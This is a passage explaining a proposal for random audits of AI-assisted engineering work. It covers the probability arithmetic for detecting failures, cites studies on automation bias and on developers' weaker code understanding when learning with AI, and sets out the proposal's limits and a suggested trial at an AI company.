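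Auditors would choose some of the work at random. If a share *f* of the work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding one. With a rate of 5%, the same chance takes 90 audits. Measuring the failure rate is harder than finding one failure. If 4 of 17 audits failed, the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 50%.

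Knowing that an audit might come could matter as much as the audit itself. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library were worse at understanding and debugging code.

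A team can understand its code well and still miss a bug, so the audits would not replace review. They would also take time from experts who already have too little. The proposal dates from October 2026, and its authors have yet to try it. They suggest a first trial at a leading AI company, with no binding penalties. Such a trial could also follow the audited work for several months to see whether teams that failed an audit had let through more bugs than teams that passed.
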